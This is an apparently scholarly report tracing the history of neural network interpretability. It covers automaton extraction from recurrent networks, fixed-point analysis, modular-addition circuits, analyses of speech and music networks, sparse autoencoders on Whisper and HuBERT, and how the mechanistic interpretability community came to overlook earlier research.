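Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a recurrent network with 70 hidden units to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. Sentences could contain relative clauses inside relative clauses, so a verb sometimes had to agree with a noun many words earlier. The network couldn't learn the task when training included complex sentences from the start. It learned the task when Elman began with simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones to 75 per cent in stages.

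Elman then recorded the hidden activation vector after every word and applied principal component analysis. Plotting these vectors along one or two components gave a path for each sentence. The paths for "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy" differed along the second component from the opening noun until the main verb, then converged. The hidden state therefore encoded whether the subject was singular or plural until the main verb, which had to agree with it. Along two other components, a relative clause followed the same path as a main clause but shifted to one side, and shifted again for each deeper level of embedding. This pattern degraded after about three levels.

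Elman had 70 components and could choose the ones that showed a clear pattern, and he didn't alter the activity to see whether the network depended on it. The paths also don't give a full set of rules.

### From cells to a machine

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, a table giving the next state for each state and input symbol, and a list of states in which it accepts the string it has read. A network's activity varies continuously, so extracting an automaton requires deciding which activation vectors count as the same state. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues divided each unit's range into q equal intervals, which splits the space of N units into q^N cells.

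A network with one hidden unit is enough to show the procedure. It should accept a string of zeros and ones if the number of ones is even. As in the networks that Giles's group used, each input symbol has its own weights. With σ as the function that squashes totals into the range from 0 to 1, the unit's activity y changes as follows:

after a 0: y → σ(8y − 4),  after a 1: y → σ(4 − 8y)

The activity starts at 0.7. An input of zero leaves it on the same side of 0.5, and an input of one moves it to the other side. The network accepts if the activity ends above 0.5.

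We divide the range into four cells. Starting from 0.7, we try both symbols and note which cells they lead to. For each new cell, we try both symbols again from the first value that landed there, and we stop when no new cells appear.

| Cell | First value | Accepts? | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.70 | Yes | 0.83, cell B | 0.17, cell C |
| B (0.75 to 1) | 0.83 | Yes | 0.93, cell B | 0.07, cell C |
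| C (0 to 0.25) | 0.17 | No | 0.07, cell C | 0.93, cell B |

A and B both accept, both lead to B after a zero, and both lead to C after a one. No further input can distinguish them, so a standard algorithm merges them. The two remaining states represent an even and an odd number of ones. We then test the machine on new strings. For 1011, which has three ones, it passes through C, C, B and C and rejects. The network also rejects the string, with a final activity of 0.02.

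Giles and colleagues tried this on a random ten-state grammar that they had not inspected. They extracted machines from several networks with several values of q, and guessed that the small machine that kept recurring was the right one. The guess was correct, although the networks misclassified some of the 65,535 test strings.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested how good such machines generally are. They trained 25 networks on 1,000 strings from another ten-state machine, extracted automata with q from 2 to 10, and kept the automata that classified every training string correctly. The table gives the percentage of test strings misclassified.

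| Length of test strings | Network | Smallest machine kept | Other machines kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.02 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 4.59 | 0.02 | 4.41 |

The smallest automaton did far better than the network it was extracted from because small errors in the network's activity build up over a long string, while an automaton is always in exactly one state. With only 100 training strings, the advantage on short strings vanished, and both got about 38 per cent wrong.

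### Does the partition create the machine?

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argued that these methods can return a finite machine where none exists. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs, and vectors in the same cell may not. Kolen started 1,000 copies of a network with three recurrent units within 0.01 of one point. After 17 steps, some copies gave one output and some gave the other, and after 50 they had spread across the whole region that the network visits. Using smaller cells for such a network would delay this divergence but not prevent it.

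Kolen also described an observer watching a dot on spinning wheels that turn at many speeds. If the observer records only whether the dot is on the left or right, the resulting sequences need one class of grammar, but dividing the circle into three regions requires a more complex class. Kolen concluded that the researcher's choice of regions determines what kind of machine the system appears to be. Because the example pools many wheels, it is less direct evidence about a single trained network than the spreading points are.

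The same problem can arise in the even-odd task. Suppose that training had produced weaker weights:

after a 0: y → σ(3y − 1.5),  after a 1: y → σ(1.5 − 3y)

With two cells, extraction returns the correct even-odd machine. With three, either symbol moves the activity from the starting cell to the middle one, at 0.65 or 0.35, where it stays, so the extracted machine accepts every string. Neither machine describes the network well, because every symbol brings the activity closer to 0.5. After 20 symbols it is within 0.001 of 0.5, and even slight noise would erase the memory. The original network gives the even-odd machine with two, three or four cells.

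Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, replied with a theoretical argument that a network that behaves like a finite automaton even with noise must keep a separate region of its state space for each of the automaton's states. A fine enough partition of such a network's state space will recover the automaton, so the automaton isn't an artifact of the partition. The network with strong weights meets this condition, unlike the one with weak weights.

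*Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995) turned the reply into a test by extracting a machine from each network at two resolutions and checking whether the finer one had more states. The networks had two units each and were trained on seven sets of strings that Masaru Tomita devised in 1982. When the networks had just learned their examples, only two looked like finite automata. The machine from one of the others grew from 7,123 states to 39,200 at the finer resolution. Further training turned two more networks into finite automata, but the remaining three had still not become finite automata after 10,000 passes through the data. Kolen's warning therefore applied to those three, which the test could identify.

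One of these changes happened in a single pass. The weights moved by a total distance of 0.004, and the extracted machine went from as many as 2,564 states to the four that Tomita had found by exhaustive search. The network had already fitted its examples before this pass.

Automaton extraction counts as "continued" because research on it went on after the circuits era began. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) obtained faithful automata for all of Tomita's languages by merging states instead of dividing the network's state space into a grid. They also found that extraction works better if training continues after the network has mastered the language, which fits what Blair and Pollack saw.

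### Fidelity, accuracy and the standards for circuits

Other researchers were extracting if-then rules from networks without recurrence, and the field needed common standards. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed the standards that most people adopted. The table lists the four criteria for rule quality, as Zhou (2004) defines them in *Rule Extraction*, and their nearest equivalents for circuits. The equivalents come mostly from the 2022 study in which Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about Mary and John.

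| Criterion for rules | Definition | Nearest equivalent for circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Share of test inputs on which rules and network agree | Faithfulness: the circuit alone behaves like the whole model |
| Accuracy | Share of test inputs the rules get right | Usually not separated from faithfulness |
| Consistency | Rules from different training runs classify inputs alike | Not part of the 2022 criteria |
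| Comprehensibility | Number of rules, and of conditions in each | Minimality: the circuit has no unnecessary parts |

Wang's group added completeness, which requires that the circuit leave out nothing the model uses for the task.

Zhou pointed out that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. When a network gets an input wrong, the extracted rules can match the network's output or the correct answer, but not both. Omlin and Giles's best machines were almost perfect on long strings, so they must have given different answers from their networks on over 4 per cent of those strings. Zhou proposed ignoring fidelity when the aim is to obtain good rules, and ignoring accuracy when the aim is to understand the network. Kolen had already distinguished these aims, noting that an engineer can throw the network away after extracting a machine. Zhou's reference list omits Kolen, so the distinction provisionally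 counts as a rediscovery, though the formal argument about the conflict is Zhou's own.

The same conflict appears again in work on circuits. By Zhou's reasoning, a partial circuit is a worse explanation of the full model if it outscores that model on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

Fidelity compares only outputs, so extracted rules could score 100 per cent while working quite differently from the network. Circuits have a clear advantage here because they consist of the network's own parts, which researchers can intervene on. But a list of parts isn't an algorithm, and a circuit can be faithful without anyone understanding it. In Geiger's causal abstraction, which combines the two approaches, researchers state an algorithm and then test it by swapping internal activity between runs. In the even-odd network, copying the activity after the string 10 into a run on 11 changes the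 answer from "even" to "odd", as it should if the network uses that algorithm.

### Fixed points

Some recurrent networks don't implement a finite automaton that could be extracted. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes networks that learn languages no finite automaton can process, such as any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These networks rely on how their activity moves through state space.

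Fixed-point analysis studies that movement without dividing the space into cells. David Sussillo and Omri Barak set out the modern version in 2013. For a network that updates its hidden vector h to F(h) while the input stays constant, the method searches for vectors that minimise

q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖²

Where q is zero, the activity stays still, and where q is small, it moves slowly. Close to a fixed point h*, a small displacement δ changes almost linearly:

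F(h* + δ) ≈ h* + Jδ

J is the matrix of derivatives of F. Along certain directions, called eigenvectors, J multiplies a displacement by a number λ. The displacement dies away if λ is between −1 and 1, though slowly if λ is just below 1, and grows if λ is outside that range.

With a single unit, J is an ordinary slope. When the original even-odd network reads zeros, it has fixed points at 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98, with slopes of 0.17, 2 and 0.17. The outer two are stable and store "odd" and "even", and the middle one is the unstable boundary between them. The version with weak weights has only one fixed point, at 0.5, with a slope of 0.75. This network therefore forgets, which the two-cell extraction didn't show.

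In 2013, Sussillo and Barak trained a network to remember the direction of the latest pulse on each of three inputs. The network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of directions, and unstable fixed points between them that governed how it switched from one to another. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a technical report co-written by Giles in the 1990s, had already treated a recurrent network as a set of dynamical systems, one for each input symbol. The 2013 paper made the dynamical approach practical for much larger networks and showed that slow points can matter as much as true fixed points.

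In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether a review is favourable. The slow points lay almost along a line. Words such as "good" and "bad" pushed the activity in opposite directions along it, neutral words hardly moved it, and the final position determined the answer. With λ = 0.99, a push fades to about a third of its size after 100 words, so the position acts as a running total. The group found the same arrangement in several types of recurrent network and on more than one collection of reviews. Their study explained how a network builds up the kind of judgement that Radford had found stored in the sentiment unit.

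A running total can't explain how "not" changes the effect of "good". In 2020 Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how words like "not" change the effect of other words, and added these changes to a simple model that scores each word separately. This recovered more than 90 per cent of the recurrent network's advantage over the simple model. The result is stronger evidence than a clear plot because it shows how much of the network's performance the explanation accounts for.

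### Complete algorithms in transformers

The best-known complete algorithm of the circuits era is for modular addition. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that adds two numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder after division by 113. It represents each number as an angle, as on a clock face, and combines the angles with trigonometric identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

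The score for each possible answer c is roughly the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over five values of k, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Every term equals 1 when c is correct. With a single value of k, the runner-up would score 0.998, barely less than the correct answer. Summing over five values widens the gap because each k has a different runner-up.

The even-odd task is the same problem with 2 in place of 113, and each 1 in the input rotates the clock by half a turn. If a network kept a running total, automaton extraction could in principle recover 113 states in a ring and the correct transitions between them. It wouldn't reveal the rotation that the transformer uses to do the arithmetic. The algorithm that Nanda's group found was therefore new, but earlier researchers had already aimed to explain a whole network. The work on automata had already addressed whether people can recover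 a complete algorithm from trained weights, but "Zoom In" cites none of it, so this report classifies it as "overlooked". Barez and colleagues now include Giles, Omlin and Elman in the history of mechanistic interpretability.

Two older problems reappeared with the new result. Removing everything except the five frequencies improved the transformer's predictions, so the explanation again outperformed the network it described. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues also found in 2023 that modest changes to the architecture can produce a different algorithm for the same sums, so an explanation of one network may fail the 1995 consistency test. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported the clock outside toy models, in mid-sized language models that represent numbers on a helix and add them by a similar rotation.

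In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues revisited the question of what counts as a state by training transformers on sequences from processes with a few hidden states. An ideal observer can't see the current state but can update the probability of each state after every symbol. With three hidden states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and for one of their processes the possible points form a fractal. A linear probe of the transformer's activations reproduced that fractal, though the transformer may not use the probabilities the probe recovers.

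This work extends a theory that the physicist James Crutchfield and others developed from the 1980s, which groups histories together if they predict the same future. Kolen appealed to that theory, and Blair and Pollack used it to analyse their networks. Pollack had already reported fractal sets of states in recurrent networks in 1991. The 2024 study added a prediction, from the data alone, of which fractal should appear.

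Researchers have since found continuous states in a large language model. In 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line on a curve that twists through several dimensions, and attention heads rotate this curve to compare the count with the line's width. Karpathy had already found a cell that tracked line position in 2015, but the curve and the comparison were new findings.

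Gurnee's group also found that sparse dictionary features divide the curve into overlapping stretches, each active for a certain range of counts. Giles's grid divided a continuous space in much the same way, and Kolen's objection applies again, because the number of stretches may depend on the dictionary and not on the model. One could adapt Blair and Pollack's test to check this, by training dictionaries of different sizes and seeing whether the number of features along the curve keeps growing.

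## Networks that process sound

Researchers could check extracted automata against a known grammar, and they can check speech networks in a similar way. Phoneticians have long classified phonemes, the 40 or so basic sounds of English, by how the mouth produces them. Researchers can therefore test whether a speech network's hidden activity follows the same classification.

### NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained a network called NETtalk to turn spelling into phonemes. It reads seven letters at a time and pronounces the middle one. Each position has 29 input units, which makes 203 in all. These feed 80 hidden units and then 26 output units. Twenty-one of the outputs stand for articulatory features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, and the other five stand for stress and syllable boundaries. A commercial synthesiser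 turned the phonemes into audible speech.

After training on the 1,000 most common English words, NETtalk got 95 per cent of their phonemes right. A network with no hidden units reached 82 per cent. NETtalk had 18,629 weights, far too many to read by eye, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg looked at the activity of the hidden units. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given letter. One responded only to vowels, but most were involved in more than one regularity, much like the units that Olah and colleagues later called polysemantic.

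To find structure in the whole layer, they used hierarchical clustering:

1. For each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, such as "c" pronounced as "k", average the hidden activation vector over the training words.
2. Compute the distance between every pair of averages.
3. Join the two closest, then keep joining the closest groups, taking the distance between two groups to be the distance between their farthest members.

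The order of the joins forms a tree whose main division separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Vowel correspondences grouped mainly by letter, and consonant correspondences more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, and no unit in one network had an identifiable counterpart in another, but the trees were nearly the same.

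Some of this structure may have little to do with learning. The output code already assigned a height to vowels but not to most consonants, so training pushed the two groups apart. Vowels also tend to appear next to consonants, so even random weights might partly separate the two groups' averages. Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not report testing an untrained network.

*Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, a follow-up, addressed the problem of the output code by using one without articulatory features. Vowels and consonants still separated, with the vowels arranged by height and by place in the mouth. The network's mistakes followed the same pattern. This led to the discovery that much of the arrangement is already present in which letters English uses to spell which vowels, so the network could have learned it from spelling alone.

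The comparison of three networks is directly relevant to the universality claim in "Zoom In", but "Zoom In" does not cite it, so this report rates it "overlooked". What the three networks shared was in groups of units rather than single units, which is one of the difficulties that Li and colleagues later met in 2015.

### Reading the weights of a sonar classifier

In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained small networks to tell whether a sonar echo came from a metal cylinder or a similarly shaped rock. They had 208 echoes, each reduced to 60 numbers for the energy in different frequency bands, and used half for training and half for testing. When both halves covered all the angles from which the sonar had struck the targets, a network with 12 hidden units classified 90.4 per cent of the test echoes correctly, compared with 73.1 per cent for a network with no hidden units. Three trained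 listeners scored between 88 and 97 per cent.

Gorman and Sejnowski related the features each hidden unit extracted to the pattern of its input weights, and found that these features resembled those listeners reported using. The comparison is loose because the listeners heard the full signal and may have used information missing from the network's 60 input numbers.

Researchers later found that a single flat boundary can separate all 208 echoes, so the task doesn't strictly require hidden units. Separating only the 104 training echoes would mean little, because a theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that such a boundary exists for about 96 per cent of all possible ways to label 104 points in 60 dimensions. For 208 points, it exists for fewer than one labelling in a billion. But many boundaries fit the training echoes, and someone who has only those echoes can't tell which boundaries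 will also fit the rest. The hidden units did help in practice, and the features Gorman and Sejnowski described belong to one solution among several.

In *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, Plaut and Hinton (1987) trained a network to distinguish noisy patterns resembling formants, the frequency bands that give vowels their character. Its weights formed a set of filters. DeMetz and Brooks (1993) plotted the first-layer weights of an acoustic classifier as they changed during training. They also applied singular value decomposition, which finds the input patterns that a layer of weights amplifies most.

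### Phonemes in deep speech networks

Most later speech networks take in a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and brightness showing energy. In 2009 Honglak Lee and colleagues trained a network on unlabeled spectrograms of speech. When they displayed some of its 300 first-layer features, several looked like the spectrograms of particular phonemes.

In 2015 Tasha Nagamine, Michael Seltzer and Nima Mesgarani examined a network trained with labels to recognise phonemes. They borrowed a measure from research on human brain recordings, counting for each unit and phoneme how many other phonemes produced a significantly different response. Units in every layer were selective, usually for a family of sounds made in a similar way, such as nasals or fricatives, and less often for a single phoneme. Deeper layers responded more consistently to different pronunciations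 of the same phoneme.

That network was trained on phoneme labels, which could explain why it represented phonemes. In 2017 Belinkov and Glass studied a system trained without such labels, which turns speech directly into letters. They trained a probe on each layer to identify the phoneme in each short slice of sound. Accuracy rose through the recurrent layers up to the fifth of seven, then fell. The last layers may convert sounds into spelling, the reverse of NETtalk's task, which would explain the fall. In 2021 Ankita Pasad and colleagues used canonical correlation to compare the layers of wav2vec 2.0, a network trained mostly on unlabelled speech, and again found phonetic information strongest in the middle layers.

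### Music classifiers that rely on the wrong cues

Music has no agreed list of basic units like the phonemes of speech, and a music classifier can be accurate while relying on irrelevant cues. In 2014 Bob Sturm called such a system a "horse", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. To detect horses, Sturm altered recordings in ways that don't change the genre for a listener, such as mild filtering. Sturm could move a classifier's score from near perfect to no better than chance by choosing different filters.

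This shows that the classifiers depended on something other than what listeners mean by genre. It also exaggerates how fragile they were in normal use, because Sturm could keep trying filters until one changed the answer. If each filter has a 20 per cent chance of changing the answer, the chance that at least one of 20 filters does so is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent.

In 2017, Saumitra Mishra, Sturm and Simon Dixon introduced SoundLIME, a method for finding such cues in single predictions. It adapts LIME to audio by cutting a recording into pieces by time, frequency or both, and silencing some of them, much as LIME deletes words from a text. The researchers applied it to systems that detect singing. One, a decision tree, was 71.4 per cent accurate, but the explanations helped them show that it failed to generalise. For a convolutional network, the explanations often agreed with saliency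 maps.

### Explanations that have to be heard

LIME works on photographs partly because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. In a spectrogram, one sound is often spread over several separate regions, some of which it shares with other sounds. A voice singing at 200 hertz also produces energy at 400, 600 and 800 hertz, and so on, while a violin playing at 300 hertz also produces energy at 600 and 900. Silencing the region around 600 hertz therefore removes part of both. A listener may also learn little even from a correct map, because few people can look at a patch of a spectrogram and imagine its sound.

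In 2015, Keunwoo Choi and colleagues turned the features of a music network into sound. They used Zeiler and Fergus's procedure to trace a unit's activity back to the spectrogram, which recorded the energy at each frequency but not the timing of the waves, known as phase. Recreating sound requires phase, so they took it from the original recording. After listening to the results, they described some units as responding to the starts of notes and others to bass or drums. The original phase carries information that the unit may not have used, and the descriptions depended on the listener, as descriptions of synthesised images depend on the viewer. The verdict is "extended" because Choi's group built openly on the work on images.

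Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, avoid the spectrogram. They describe a sound as a sum of wavelets, short pulses that each have a position in time and a scale, and attribute the output to these:

saliency = |∂f(W⁻¹(z)) / ∂z|

Here z lists the strengths of the wavelets, W⁻¹ turns them back into sound, and f is the classifier's score. The simplest wavelets replace two neighbouring samples x₁ and x₂ with a = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Suppose the network computes x₁ − x₂, so it responds only to sudden changes. A saliency map over the samples gives both a score of 1. A map over the wavelets scores a at 0 and d at 1.41, which shows that only the change matters. Because the transformation is reversible, a researcher can keep the wavelets that matter most and play them as sound.

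Kasmi and colleagues also apply integrated gradients to wavelets, with a baseline in which every wavelet is zero. For sound, this baseline is silence, which represents the absence of input more naturally than a black image does. They cite SoundLIME only in a list of LIME's audio variants, but their work counts as "extended" because it builds mainly on gradient methods, which they credit.

### A comparison with human auditory cortex

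Researchers have also compared networks with human hearing. In 2018 Alexander Kell and colleagues trained a convolutional network to identify which of 587 words occurred in a two-second clip and which of 41 genres a piece of music belonged to, both with background noise. The two tasks shared the early layers and then had separate branches. The network's errors in noise were much like those of human listeners.

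Kell's group then used brain scans of people listening to 165 everyday sounds. For each small region of auditory cortex, they fitted a linear regression to predict its response from the activity in one layer of the network, and tested it on sounds left out of the fit. The network predicted responses better than a standard model built from hand-designed filters. Middle layers best predicted responses in primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to receive sound, and later layers best predicted responses in the areas around it.

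A regression can predict brain activity from the part of a layer that resembles the brain while ignoring the rest. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues looked for differences that such a regression could miss. They used a gradient search, like activation maximisation, to synthesise sounds that produced nearly the same activity in a late layer as a recorded word did. The network classified both as the same word, but people often couldn't recognise the synthetic version. That year Greta Tuckute and colleagues compared many audio networks with brain scans. Most predicted the scans better than the hand-designed filters did and showed a similar match between depth and brain area. The 2018 result therefore generalises, but predicting brain activity doesn't establish that a network hears as people do.

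### Sparse autoencoders on Whisper and HuBERT

Current work on speech networks relies heavily on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every encoder layer of two transformers, Whisper and HuBERT. OpenAI's Whisper turns speech into text and was trained on 680,000 hours of labelled recordings. HuBERT was trained on 60,000 hours of English speech to predict labels for hidden stretches of sound. Each SAE had 6,144 features, of which an average of 50 were active for every 20 milliseconds of audio.

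Some entries responded to laughter, sighs or whispering, and one pair in HuBERT marked the beginning and end of speech. To look for phonemes, Aparin and colleagues labelled an entry with a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the slices where the entry was active. They counted a slice as correct if at least one active entry had the right label. By this measure, the last layers scored 92 per cent for Whisper and 89 per cent for HuBERT.

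The measure is lenient because it does not penalise wrong labels. If 50 active entries had labels drawn at random from 39 phonemes, at least one would be right 73 per cent of the time. In practice, fewer entries would pass the activity threshold, and the labels are far from random. Still, a test that allowed only one guess per slice would be more informative.

Papers had described phoneme detectors since 2015. Aparin and colleagues cite neither Nagamine nor Belinkov and Glass, and they present the phoneme features among their own results. Their finding that speech networks contain components selective for phonemes is therefore provisionally a rediscovery. Their addition was to find these components as sparse directions in networks trained without phoneme labels.

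The SAE study also repeated an earlier finding, that the code is spread over many components. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had found that no single unit or connection in NETtalk was essential. In the SAE study, erasing the spoken letter "A" required removing about 1,150 entries, and erasing a speaker's accent required removing about 2,000. Other vowels were not erased until more than 27 per cent of entries had been removed, so the vowels were partly separated.

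Aparin and colleagues also report that more than half of the features reappear when they train an SAE from a different random seed. They count two features as a match if the slices on which they are active have an IoU score, the overlap measure from Network Dissection, above 0.5. For HuBERT on speech, 3,164 of the 6,144 features in the last layer matched, or 51 per cent, but only 419 did in the first. On recordings of everyday sounds, 30 per cent matched in the last layer. Between HuBERT and Whisper, only 180 features in the last layer matched. This small overlap between the networks is weak support for universality, although they were trained on different tasks and different data.

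In a practical test, the group tried to reduce Whisper's tendency to transcribe speech that isn't there. They found the 100 SAE entries that best predicted such errors, shifted each one in the opposite direction, and compared the results with those of an ordinary steering vector. The table gives the percentage of recordings without speech in which Whisper detected speech, and the percentage of words it got wrong in real speech.

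| Recordings | No steering | Ordinary vector | SAE, moderate | SAE, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musan (music and noise) | 33 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| FSD50K (everyday sounds) | 26 | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| WHAM | 51 | 32 | 14 | 3 |
| Real speech, words wrong | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 98.4 |

Moderate steering removed about 70 per cent of the false speech detections with little loss in performance, but strong steering made Whisper useless. The detections come from Whisper's own estimate of whether speech is present, so they only approximate how often it would invent text. The SAE did better than the ordinary steering vector here, unlike in AxBench, but the two methods used different recordings and the group tested only a few steering strengths.

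Aparin and colleagues, like Kell, compared their features with brain activity, using electrical recordings from the scalps of 19 people listening to audiobooks. Some features were significantly correlated with the signal at one electrode, up to half a second after the sound, and many of these responded to particular vowels. Aparin and colleagues do not cite Kell's study either.

They tried to have other models label the features but ran into the difficulty that Choi's group had addressed by listening. A captioning model described the sounds that activated each feature, and a language model summarised the captions. This worked for alarms and birdsong, but it labelled a feature that responded to the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking", because the captioning model had learned mainly from music and everyday sounds.

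*Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) avoids captions by fitting linear mappings from SAE features to measurable properties of sound. These are pitch, loudness and timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin on the same note. It uses the spectral centroid, the average frequency weighted by energy, as a stand-in for timbre. A sound with three units of energy at 200 hertz and one at 1,000 has a centroid of (3 × 200 + 1,000) / 4 = 400 hertz. A pure tone at 400 hertz has the same centroid but sounds quite different, so a feature that tracks the centroid captures only part of timbre.

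Some of this recent work also omits the early history of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) describes SAEs as originally developed in mechanistic interpretability, and Aparin and colleagues credit the idea to Lee Sharkey's group in 2023. SPINE and older sparse autoencoders predate that work.

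## Why earlier work was missed, and whether the field accumulates

Researchers usually credit a method to the paper where they learned it. The 2026 speech studies that trace sparse autoencoders to 2023 did this, and so did the guide that credited activation patching to the wrong paper. The work that researchers remember therefore depends heavily on what they read, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how two groups studying language models came to read different papers.

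### Two communities with different reading lists

Circuits research began in computer vision, which dominated machine learning in 2020. Saphra found that at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, over three times as many papers that year cited the main vision conference as cited any computational linguistics conference. In 2021 the circuits researchers, some of whom had moved to Anthropic, turned to language models. By then, language researchers had spent about five years training probes, removing units and arguing over correlation and causation. They had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, and since 2020 an interpretability track at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

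The newcomers mostly came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. Many believed that language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers didn't know this community existed, and the newcomers may have taken those researchers' absence from the forums for lack of interest.

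Funding and training reinforced the separation, so earlier work could be overlooked without anyone deciding to ignore it. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, gave millions of dollars to mechanistic research. From 2021, a training programme called MATS brought in people with no background in machine learning. Popular guides started their coverage of language models with work from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could finish one without learning about the probes of 2016 or the ablations of 2019. One critic within AI safety reported hearing people advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature.

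The two groups clashed once mechanistic researchers began publishing at academic conferences. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov complained that the representation engineering paper from Andy Zou's group ignored about five years of earlier research, and Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year for reinventing probing. Such posts show that some researchers were irritated, but they are poor evidence of how often people repeated older results. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to a community partly by the lead authors' professional networks, so some of the difference they describe comes from how they sorted the papers.

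Another explanation is that researchers neglected early work on internal representations because few of them needed it yet. Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that saliency maps and studies of individual neurons appeared at about the same time, early in modern deep learning. Saliency attracted more attention because most networks were classifiers, and users wanted to know why an input had received its label. The question of what networks had learned became more pressing when networks trained on general text began to handle many tasks.

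Neither explanation accounts for the oldest omissions. Erhan and colleagues overlooked Ronald Williams's gradient search in 2009, before either community existed. The precedent for attribution patching was in pruning research and the precedent for one claim about superposition was in psychology, so a mechanistic researcher who had read every BlackboxNLP paper could still have missed both. The split between the communities better explains the neglect of automata, because language researchers kept using automata theory while it remained niche in mechanistic work.

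### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

"Mechanistic" came to describe people as well as methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of the word, and the table applies each to three examples: the 2019 study in which Yair Lakretz and colleagues removed a language model's units one at a time, a linear probe that a safety researcher describes on a forum, and a saliency map from 2013.

| Meaning | What it covers | Lakretz's ablations | Probe on a forum | Saliency map |
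|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Yes | No | No |
| Broad technical | Any description of a network's internals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow cultural | Any work from the mechanistic community | No | Yes | No |
| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some researchers want a stricter technical meaning that requires a complete causal path from input to output. This would exclude even induction heads, the cooperating attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B", because they account for how the model finds what followed an earlier "A" but not for how it recognises the repeating pattern.

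The usual meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" has also widened. According to the forum post *What did "scheming" and "mech interp" mean pre-2023?*, the term once meant reverse-engineering a network into parts that people can understand. It now covers any use of weights or activity to explain behaviour, and people call the original aim "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability. Readers may therefore think a 2022 claim that mechanistic interpretability could expose a deceptive model refers to probes, when its author meant reverse-engineering the model, which is much harder.

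Language researchers have also increasingly adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability", which Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute partly to the students and grants it attracts. The shared label makes recent work from both groups easier to find together, but it doesn't help with older papers. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that a Web of Science search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned 23 publications from 2024, compared with 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence". The search missed blog posts and papers that use mechanistic methods without the name. Searches of other databases returned irrelevant medical papers about biological mechanisms.

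### The charge of reinvention

The critic who reported the advice to junior researchers argued in 2023 that safety researchers had repeated several older lines of research under new names. One example was superposition, which the critic compared with entanglement. The critic also considered contrast-consistent search a kind of probing, and said that the 2022 paper on it did not discuss the probing literature. A reader suggested adding causal scrubbing, because it resembles the work on causal abstraction that Atticus Geiger and colleagues had been publishing since 2020.

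The most far-reaching comparison was with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit a specification or a set of examples. To explain a circuit, a researcher guesses which algorithm the network runs and then tests the guess. The critic argued that guessing from inputs and outputs is a form of program synthesis, and that guessing from the weights is much like translating between programming languages. Both were hard to automate, and even translation from Python to Java still relied on many handwritten rules. People can read both of those languages, but nobody can read a network's weights that way.

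Researchers had managed the guessing by hand, but only for tasks so simple that they could have written the program themselves. The critic concluded that the work would not scale unless the guessing was automated, and recommended building on existing methods for turning networks into decision trees or short programs.

The critic also drew a warning from research on compressing networks. In 2020 Ramanujan and colleagues showed that deleting weights from a random, untrained network can leave a subnetwork that performs a task. A circuit that still works after researchers delete the rest of the network may therefore be a product of the deletion, and the full network may do the task differently. The later dispute over circuits in weight-sparse transformers was about the same possibility.

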